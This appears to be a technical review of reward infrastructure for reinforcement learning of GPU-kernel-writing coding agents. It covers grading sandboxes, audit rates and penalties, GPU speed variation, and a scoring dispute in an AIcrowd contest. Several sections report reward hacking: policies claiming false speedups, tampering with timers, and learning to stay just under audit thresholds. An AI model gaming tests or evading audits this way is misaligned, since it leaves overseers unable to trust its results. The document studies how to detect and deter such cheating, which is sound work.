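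Amazon's team moved the build outside the reservation, cut the shell's start-up time to milliseconds and made profiling optional. The number of candidates evaluated per hour rose 3.6-fold on the same GPUs, but because the team made these changes together, the effect of each is unknown. The team concludes that the rate of reliable measurements limits such a search more than the number of agents does, though it has not tested this by varying the number of agents.

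Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that one extra second per episode adds 278 worker-hours over a million episodes. They compared four ways of hosting an agent's workspace. Start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110 on trivial tasks, but on a heavier task the hosted sandbox was only about twice as fast as a virtual machine. Over a million episodes of 150 actions, the slowest option needed 11,811 worker-hours and the fastest 6,495. Hosted sandboxes started fastest, and the study comes from Daytona, a company that sells them. The study excludes reward computation. By the same arithmetic, the short timing protocol would add 800 GPU-hours per million episodes and the 30-minute one 500,000.

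Yan and colleagues measured how separate grading affects training. Obtaining a fresh grading sandbox took 4.5 to 6.8% of the time per training step, and running one test suite took another 8 to 11%. Starting sandboxes in advance cut the typical wait from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds, but the sandboxes sat idle for long periods, and reserved processor time rose to 2.46 times its previous level. Three pairs of training runs were not enough to establish that the shorter wait made later training steps faster. These CPU sandboxes cost an estimated 1.7 to 4.0% of the GPU bill in total, but idle time on a scoring machine with a GPU would cost far more than idle time on them.

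In some runs, Amazon's trainer repeated the tests just before passing a batch to the learner, the part of the system that updates the model. The repeats took about 51% of the time per step, which is the closest thing to a measurement of how much time reruns add. This was the worst time to run them because the learner was idle until they finished. A rerun that starts as soon as an episode ends can overlap with other episodes.

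Reusing a scoring machine saves start-up time, but changes left over from one grading can make later ones wrong. Yan and colleagues tested this with sandboxes that they deliberately contaminated between gradings. When they reset only the code repository, 64 of 787 gradings were wrong. When they also checked and restored installed packages, home directories and running processes, none were wrong.

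They also found that their grading machines were easier to reach than they had assumed. The sandboxes blocked outgoing traffic, but an unrelated program on the same cluster could send commands into them and could have changed a grade. Each sandbox now requires a secret token for nearly every call. Another check found that six sandboxes labelled as cut off from the internet were still connected, because only one modified version of the software installed the block. Teams that rely on isolated hardware therefore need to test the isolation.

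### Measuring less

If the reward for an episode depends only on the final submission, rerunning just that version saves machine time. KernelGYM rewards every turn, so checking all of its rewards would require rerunning the code from every turn.

Rerunning only large claims saves more, but it works better when the reward grows with the speedup, because large false claims then do the most damage. Under CUDA Agent's reward levels, a false 1.1× speedup over torch.compile can earn as much as a false 15×, so rerunning only claims of 3× or more would miss much of what an agent could gain by cheating.

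Qu and colleagues instead ran their robustness check automatically only when a kernel set a new best. The check tries extra input shapes and extreme values. They also ran the full set of checks on every kernel they sent to the leaderboard. This policy cut the number of robustness checks per candidate from 0.66 to 0.27, and about 95% of new bests still got one. It suits a search, where few kernels matter in the end, but in training every rewarded submission changes the model, including those that set no record.

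The harness can stop timing a kernel early when the result is clear. Suppose a single run has a standard deviation of 3% of the baseline's time, and the harness checks whether a kernel takes less than 95% of that time. A kernel that takes 50% is 15 standard deviations below the limit after one run, while a kernel that takes 94% needs about 36 runs to be two standard errors below it. Most of the timing runs can therefore go to the few submissions near a reward threshold. But early stopping only reduces the time spent averaging out noise. It doesn't help detect tampering, because a submission that has tampered with the timer also looks clearly faster after one run.

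The last option is to train on a quick timing and audit some submissions with a strict one. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses the median of five runs and caps the logarithm of the speedup at the equivalent of 16×. The SOL-ExecBench protocol uses 36 times as many runs. With a quick timing, the policy may drift towards code whose speed the timing overestimates. *Janus* (2026) shows this kind of drift in protein design, where a search followed a fixed predictor of fluorescence. The predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. Reporting the audit results would not stop such drift, so they have to change the reward.

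### The penalty that makes cheating unprofitable

Suppose honest code for a task earns a reward h, and a false speedup earns g more. The harness audits each submission with probability p, and a cheat that it catches gets h − F. Cheating then earns, on average,

(1 − p)(h + g) + p(h − F).

This is less than h if

F > g(1 − p)/p.

Under CUDA Agent's levels, a correct but slow kernel earns 1 and a false speedup can earn 3, so g is 2.

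| Share audited | Smallest penalty F | Reward for a caught cheat must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −1 |
| 25% | 6 | −5 |
| 10% | 18 | −17 |
| 5% | 38 | −37 |
| 1% | 198 | −197 |

If caught cheats get only the usual −1 for a wrong answer, the harness has to audit more than half of all submissions to deter cheating. Capping the reward reduces the number of audits needed. With Kevin's uncapped reward, a false 15× speedup earns 14 more than unimproved code, so at a 10% audit rate the penalty has to exceed 126.

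The formula assumes that audits are random, that the submission cannot behave differently during one, and that an audit catches every false speedup it examines. If audits catch only a fraction d, then pd replaces p. With d at 80%, the penalty needed at a 10% audit rate rises from 18 to 23. A rerun with the same flawed timer catches none of the tricks that exploit the flaw, so d is zero for those tricks and no penalty is large enough to deter them.

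Another assumption is that the audit never punishes honest code. If two timings of the same honest code have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3%, their difference has a standard deviation of 4.2%. A harness that penalized every submission whose first timing was at least 5% better than the audit's would punish about 12% of honest ones. At a tolerance of 15%, it would punish about one in 5,000, but a cheating agent could then safely claim a false speedup of a little under 15%.

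The policy also has to receive the penalty often enough to learn from it. *Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data* (2012) balances a fine against an audit rate in the same way to deter hired database providers from cheating. Under its contract, the owner also sends a small share of queries to a second server and audits if the answers differ. A company can read such a contract and decide not to cheat, but a policy learns mostly from the penalties it receives. The lowest cheating rate among current models in Gray Swan's general tests is 0.8%. At that rate, about eight of the 1,024 submissions in a step would cheat, and a 10% audit would catch fewer than one of them on average and miss about seven.

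### Audits in training

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested audits on programming problems, using correctness tests instead of timings. An answer that passed a weak test earned a reward of 3.5, and one that failed earned 0.5. The trainer ran a strict test on a third of the passing answers, and a caught cheat got −2.5. By the formula, deterring cheating with random audits at that rate requires a reward below about −5.6 for caught cheats, so cheating should still have earned more on average than failing. With random audits of single answers, 46 to 56% of attempts late in training were indeed cheats.

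Changing which answers were audited, with the same penalty and audit rate, drove cheating close to zero within about ten steps. The training used GRPO, so a cheating answer gains most when few other attempts at the same task pass. In a group of 16, a lone passing answer gets an advantage of 3.75, while each of eight passing answers gets 0.97. The trainer therefore audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes. For timings, an equivalent might be to start with groups where only one or two submissions have a large reported speedup, but nobody in this study tried that.

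Raising the penalty to make up for a low audit rate can make models less accurate. On a second task, a caught cheat got −5.94, well below the −2.4 that the formula requires, and cheating fell. But the models ended 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate on new problems than with the targeted audits. This is partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which limits how far a penalty of any size can lower the caught cheat's advantage. Meanwhile, every other attempt in the group gets a positive advantage, including cheats that escaped the audit.

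Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, varied the audit rate (p) while holding its product with the fine (p × F) constant. Their policy answered general questions, and a flawed reward model scored the answers. An audit replaced that score with a more accurate one and fined the policy if the original score was much too high. Auditing 20% of answers with a mild fine beat auditing 2% with a fine ten times as large, by about 4 points in a judge's comparisons. The rare, severe audits were hardly better than none. Some of this gap is expected, because each audit also removes the false gain, and audits were ten times as frequent at the higher rate.

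Their random audits did as well per audit as ones aimed at suspicious answers, which seems to contradict the result on programming problems, but the targeting was different. Wang and colleagues audited any answer whose score exceeded a second model's by a fixed amount, and found a small excess of answers just below that limit, a first sign that the policy was learning to avoid it. A rule that reruns every speedup above 3× would similarly encourage the agent to aim just below the limit, at 2.9× for example.

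Smaller experiments also suggest that partial audits can work. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a correction based on auditing a quarter of accepted answers made a small model cheat less on a digit-replacement task.

### Rewards that arrive late

In synchronous training, the learner waits until every episode in the batch has a reward. In asynchronous training, it can update the model from finished episodes while others are still running. In 7.5 hours, Du and colleagues completed three synchronous steps and seven asynchronous ones, but the asynchronous run had faster hardware for its updates. After correcting for this, they estimate 1.9 hours per synchronous step and 1.0 per asynchronous step.

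A rerun delays the reward, and if the model changes in the meantime, the learner updates it using output from an older version. Du and colleagues let the learner run at most one version ahead. With hour-long steps, a rerun that takes seconds fits within that limit, but one that queues for several hours forces the learner to pause or discard the episode.

Rare delays can hold up training even when most checks are fast. In Du and colleagues' runs, checking a submission typically took 4 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes. GRPO needs every reward in a group before it can compute any advantages, so if 1% of reruns are that slow, about 8% of groups of eight have to wait for at least one. A time limit on each rerun bounds the delay, but the trainer then has to distinguish slow code from a broken scoring machine. Du and colleagues exclude episodes that end in an infrastructure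 failure from the update, so the policy isn't penalized for a fault it didn't cause.

Random audits make the waiting worse if the strict timing is slow. Auditing 10% of submissions, each selected individually, delays 57% of groups of eight, because one audited submission delays its whole group. Auditing every submission in 10% of groups takes the same number of reruns and delays only those groups.

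## Differences between machines, and whether a timing can be reproduced

A large scoring pool has to spread its reruns over many machines, and two machines of the same model rarely run at exactly the same speed. If one submission goes to a fast GPU and another to a slow one, part of the difference in their rewards comes from the hardware. The same problem arises when somebody checks an old score on a different machine.

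### How much GPUs of the same model differ

Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, ran identical programs on more than 90% of the GPUs in five large US computing clusters and collected over 18,800 hours of data. Each cluster used a single GPU model. For a large matrix multiplication, running times within a cluster varied by 5 to 9% of the median, excluding statistical outliers. The worst outlier took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU.

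Most of the spread comes from power limits, because small manufacturing differences make some chips reach the limit at a lower clock than others. In one cluster, two GPUs at the same temperature and nearly the same power draw settled at 1,327 and 1,440 MHz, and their running times differed by 8%.

Programs limited by memory draw less power, so they vary much less. On the cluster where matrix multiplication varied by 9%, a graph algorithm and a molecular simulation varied by about 1%.

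Three recent studies cover newer hardware. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) measured Meta's data centres. *GEM* (Wawdhane, Kumar and Das, 2026) timed a language model on 16 servers with eight GPUs each. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) tested a German computing centre repeatedly for up to 14 months.

| Source | Machines | Program | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden and colleagues | Over 20,000 NVIDIA GPUs, V100 to H200 | Matrix multiplication | 1.6–14.0%, depending on the test |
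| Wawdhane and colleagues | 128 L40 GPUs | Language model | Fastest 27.7% above slowest |
| Ujeniya and colleagues | 304 A100 GPUs | Matrix multiplication | Under 5% |
| Ujeniya and colleagues | 160 A100 GPUs | Streaming data from memory | Under 0.05% |
| Ujeniya and colleagues | 992 CPU servers | Solving linear equations | Up to 5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Wawdhane and colleagues compare the two most extreme GPUs, whereas Ujeniya and colleagues leave out the top and bottom 5% of results. The language-model figure may also include differences between the host servers, since the gap within a single server was only 7.7%.

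These differences persist from run to run. Sinha and colleagues repeated the matrix multiplication on the same GPU and found a typical variation of 0.12% on one NVIDIA cluster and 0.44% on another, but 6.06% on a cluster of AMD GPUs. Repeating a timing on a slow NVIDIA GPU therefore measures that GPU's speed precisely, but the confidence interval doesn't account for differences from the rest of the pool. CUDA-L1's check on a second GPU would miss most such differences, because it allowed a 10% disagreement.

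GPUs can still differ in speed when their clocks are locked. On a 12-GPU cluster where Sinha and colleagues had administrator rights, locking the clock left a spread of about 9%, probably because the power limit still forced some GPUs below the chosen clock. Lowering the power limit from 300 to 150 watts doubled the spread to 18%. A pool therefore needs a clock that the GPU that draws the most power can sustain within the power limit.

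### Servers and cloud instances

Maricq, Duplyakin and colleagues (2018), in *Taming Performance Variability*, collected 892,964 measurements of memory, disk and network performance from 835 servers over ten months. The servers belonged to CloudLab, a research cloud that rents out whole machines, so other users' programs could not interfere.

Even after the team removed unrepresentative servers, the standard deviation in most memory and disk tests was between 0.3% and 9% of the mean. Ten measurements were enough to estimate the median to within 1% with 95% confidence when the standard deviation was 0.3%, but about 240 were needed when it was 9%.

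One slow server can greatly increase the number of measurements needed. In a memory test on nine servers, ten measurements gave the required precision. Adding a tenth, slow server raised that number to 58, and stopping at ten measurements would have produced a misleading median.

On ordinary cloud instances, timings also vary because the hardware is shared. *Software Microbenchmarking in the Cloud* examines whether small timed tests of software can detect slowdowns there. In an early version of that research, one trial on one instance could mostly detect only slowdowns of more than 20%. Using 20 instances or five trials made a 1% change detectable for some tests. A training reward based on a single timing from a random instance would therefore miss most small improvements.

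### Rewards from a mixed pool

Suppose GPU 2 takes 6% longer than GPU 1 for every program, and submission B is 3% faster than submission A:

| Program | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 ms | 212 ms |
| Submission A | 100 ms | 106 ms |
| Submission B | 97 ms | 102.8 ms |

If the harness times A on GPU 1 and B on GPU 2, and divides a stored baseline time of 200 milliseconds by each result, A gets a speedup of 2.00× and B gets 1.95×, so A ranks higher even though it is the slower program. With random assignment to the two GPUs, this happens a quarter of the time.

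GRPO magnifies even a small difference between the GPUs. If eight equally fast submissions are split evenly between them, the four on GPU 1 each get an advantage of about +0.94 and the other four get −0.94.

Timing the baseline on the same GPU as the submission fixes the problem in the example. B's speedup becomes 212 ÷ 102.8, or 2.06×, the same as it would have been on GPU 1.

Timing the baseline again doesn't correct the speedup if the two programs respond differently to the hardware. Suppose the baseline is limited by memory and takes 200 milliseconds on both GPUs, while A is limited by arithmetic. A's speedup is then 2.00× on GPU 1 and 1.89× on GPU 2. Optimization can easily create this situation. For example, merging several steps into one GPU kernel reduces memory traffic and may leave arithmetic as the limit. If instead arithmetic limits the baseline and memory limits the submission,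 the slower GPU gives the higher speedup, 2.12×.

The problem is much worse when a pool mixes hardware generations. According to specifications listed by Ujeniya and colleagues, an H100 has 1.72 times the peak double-precision arithmetic rate of an 80-gigabyte A100 but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. If a memory-limited baseline takes 20 milliseconds on the A100 and an arithmetic-limited submission takes 10, the speedup is 2.00×. If both programs scale with those specifications, they take 16.6 and 5.8 milliseconds on the H100, and the speedup is 2.86×. The measured speedup of the same code would be 43% higher if the scheduler ran both programs on the H100 instead of the A100.

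A trainer that uses GRPO can avoid most of the effect of differences between machines by timing every submission in a group on the same GPU, since the algorithm compares submissions only within the group. If timing takes 2.9 seconds per submission, a group of 16 would take 46 seconds on one GPU instead of about 3 seconds on 16 GPUs, though the total GPU time is the same. The ranking still depends on which GPU the group gets, but no submission gains an advantage from a faster machine.

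### Tuning on one machine and scoring on another

A policy usually chooses between versions of its code by timing them, so the final version suits the machine it used during the episode. For instance, the best block size for a matrix multiplication depends on the number of cores and the cache sizes. Suppose version X takes 10.0 milliseconds on the development machine and version Y takes 10.3, but on the scoring machine X takes 10.4 and Y takes 9.8. The policy submits X and gets a lower reward than it would have for Y, even though it measured carefully and reported honestly.

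The harness can reduce such losses by specifying the scoring machine's processor, clock setting and software in the information it gives the policy. It can also give the policy a development machine of the same model. If the scoring hardware stays the same throughout training, the policy may learn to write code that suits it even without access, because such code consistently earns higher rewards. The signal is much less consistent when scoring machines are assigned at random from a mixed pool.

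Differences in software and rules can be as harmful as differences in speed. One example from 2026 comes from the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a programming contest that the Alignment Research Center runs with the contest platform AIcrowd. In AIcrowd's forum thread *Feedback & Suggestions* (2026), a participant reported that submissions failed because the grader's copy of a library lacked functions that the participant's copy, version 0.5.0, had. AIcrowd replied that the graders were running version 0.8.0rc1 as the contest's first phase launched.

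In a reply to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026), another participant said they had rejected several approaches because the published settings appeared to set a 30-second limit, beyond which a submission would fail. But graded submissions had run for up to 64.8 seconds on a single test case without failing.

Scoring on a different machine exposes code that is fast only on the development machine. The code might check for a particular GPU model, read a file left there, or depend on an extra library. But a large drop in speed is weak evidence of cheating, because honest tuning or a different timing method can also cause one, and the timing method probably did in the FlashInfer contest. The harness should therefore base the reward on the rerun and penalize only when a separate check can identify a trick.

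### Identical or deliberately varied hardware

Identical scoring machines make small improvements easier to detect and scores easier to compare. But even GPUs of the same model can still differ in speed by 5% or more. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) notes that a GPU's relative speed is consistent over time, so users can profile the GPUs once, group similar ones and avoid the slow ones. Maricq and colleagues used a statistical test to find servers whose results did not match those of the others.

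The profiling program has to be demanding. A memory-limited test would have shown almost no difference between the A100s in the German centre, but a matrix multiplication revealed differences. The results carry over fairly well to other demanding programs. Eight of the ten slowest GPUs in one of Sinha and colleagues' matrix tests were also outliers when training an image classifier.

The argument for varied hardware is that a policy trained on a single model of machine may learn to write code that runs well only on that model, much as kernels in Gallego's experiment were fast only on the problem sizes used to score them. Timing each submission on several kinds of machine would reward code that runs well on all of them, and a gain from a lucky memory layout would be less likely to appear on every one.

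To do this fairly, the harness has to run every submission on every kind of machine, which multiplies the machine time. It also needs a rule for combining the results. In the example with two hardware generations, the geometric mean of 2.00× and 2.86× is 2.39×, and the minimum is 2.00×. Using the minimum would stop a policy from offsetting a poor result on one machine with a very high speedup on another, but the policy would get no credit for improvements on any machine except the one with the lowest speedup.

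Neither rule suits a designer who wants the fastest possible code for one product, since code written for an H100 may legitimately use features that older GPUs lack. That designer's pool should contain only the target hardware. If the goal is portable code, it is less expensive to compute the training reward on identical machines and test a sample of submissions on other hardware. These tests would show how much speed the code loses there, but they would not reduce that loss unless their results also affected the reward.

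### Checking a score months later

Scores can stay stable for a long time if the hardware and software don't change. Ujeniya and colleagues tested servers between May 2025 and July 2026, and each server's scores varied by less than 1%. Sinha and colleagues tested GPUs over eight weeks and found that the spread between them was about the same on every day of the week.

Updates can change every result at once. CloudLab released system images with fixes for the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws on 2 April 2018, and Maricq and colleagues ended their dataset the day before because the fixes were known to affect speed. New drivers, firmware, compilers and libraries can also affect speed. Hardware also ages, and cooling can fail. When Sinha and colleagues found two very slow GPUs in one cabinet of an oil-cooled cluster, the operators flagged the pump that stirs the oil for inspection.

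An operator can separate these causes by regularly running the same reference programs on every scoring machine, as Ujeniya and colleagues did every two weeks. If all the machines slow down after an update, the update is the likely cause, but if only one does, the fault is probably in that machine. The reference programs should include one limited by arithmetic and one limited by memory, because a problem may affect only one of them.

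Such comparisons need to cover the same machines each time. Some CloudLab results appeared to change over time because in certain periods the researchers tested a few slightly unusual servers more often than the rest.

Ujeniya and colleagues also reuse the same compiled programs, since a new build can change the speed. A re-benchmarking system builds each submission from source, so it should keep both the source and the compiled result. It also needs these records:

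| Record | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| Serial number of the GPU and name of the server | Whether the run used an unusually slow machine |
| Clock, power, temperature and the driver's reason for any slowdown | Whether power or heat limited the run |
| Versions of the driver, firmware, operating system, compiler and libraries | Whether an update changed the result |
| Version and settings of the harness | Whether the scoring rule changed |
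| Input seeds and cryptographic fingerprints of all programs | Whether a later run repeats the same test |
| Every individual timing, in order, for the baseline and the submission | Whether the summary hides drift or outliers |
| Latest results of the reference programs | Whether the machine was behaving normally |

Golden and colleagues logged the driver's reasons for clock changes during a matrix test, and 76% of the changes came from heat limits. But one cannot simply use the logs to correct a time. Ujeniya and colleagues tested two servers and found that a higher clock went with better performance on each server, but with lower performance in the combined data, because the servers differed in other ways. A correction fitted to the combined data would have made the results worse.

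Knowing which version of the harness graded a submission can settle disputes that look like hardware problems. In the AIcrowd feedback thread, a participant submitted the same code on two consecutive days and got a much larger time penalty on the second, even though the operation counts and running times were the same. AIcrowd explained that an update had changed how the harness divided time between its accounting categories, and regraded every submission received up to then. Each submission's page lists the versions used to grade it.

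Old hardware eventually leaves the pool, and even a full record of a machine can't replace it. Before retiring a machine, the operator can time a varied set of programs on both the old and the new hardware to get a rough conversion between their scores. A single conversion factor won't be enough, because programs limited by arithmetic speed up by a different amount than programs limited by memory.

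### The AIcrowd dispute

In the ARC contest, participants write programs that estimate the average outputs of neurons in a neural network from its weights, using a limited amount of computation. A library called flopscope counts the arithmetic operations. In the contest's first phase, participants could also run code outside the library, which the harness charged by time:

cost = counted operations + 100 billion × seconds of uncounted time.

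The time term made the score depend on the machine. If the uncounted code took 1.0 second on an idle machine and 1.2 seconds on a busy one, the charge rose from 100 to 120 billion operations. In a forum post, *Recommendation*, a participant reported that identical files scored quite differently at different times, and attributed this to the load on the grading machines and the processor cores assigned to each job. The post, drafted with an AI system's help, gives no scores to show how large the differences were.

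It also argued that the price was too low. Modern processors can do more than 100 billion operations per second, so participants could save by moving arithmetic out of the library. In some top submissions, counted operations made up less than 0.1% of the cost. The post offered three remedies:

- **Option A:** cap the uncounted time, so that it covers only unavoidable overhead.
- **Option B:** raise the price to match what the processor can actually do.
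- **Option C:** score only counted operations and forbid uncounted computation.

The post favoured option C as the only complete solution. Option B would still tie the score to one type of processor, and no single value fits every operation, since some run about 100 times faster than others.

The organisers accepted part of the complaint. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) acknowledges that uncounted time made some results vary, and promises to run the final evaluation on a fixed version of flopscope and publish full details. In the Phase 1 update, AIcrowd limited participants' own code to one physical core, down from 16 virtual ones, but kept the same penalty for its running time. It also announced that a private re-evaluation on new networks would decide the prizes. A participant replied that one core could still do 150 to 200 billion operations per second in matrix multiplication,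 so uncounted arithmetic still carried a smaller penalty than counted arithmetic.

An organiser said in AIcrowd's *Will the private re-evaluation verify instrumented share?* that the penalty for uncounted time had not gone up because an increase would mostly hurt honest participants. Their uncounted time came from legitimate supporting code. The organisers would instead examine suspicious submissions individually.

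The second phase uses something close to option C. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) requires all computation to go through flopscope, gives uncounted time zero weight and caps that time at 0.4 seconds per network. The measured compute for a given set of operations no longer depends on the processor, but whether a program stays under the cap still does. A program that needs 0.38 seconds on an idle machine could exceed the limit on a busy one and lose credit for that network.

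Re-benchmarking cannot adopt option C, because it is supposed to reward short running times on real hardware. Regrading is also harder in training than in a contest. AIcrowd could correct its leaderboard after changing the harness, but a model trained on a faulty reward keeps the effects unless the team returns to an earlier copy and repeats the training. This is a strong reason to keep the scoring machines and their software unchanged during a training run, and to save a copy of the model before any update to them that cannot wait.
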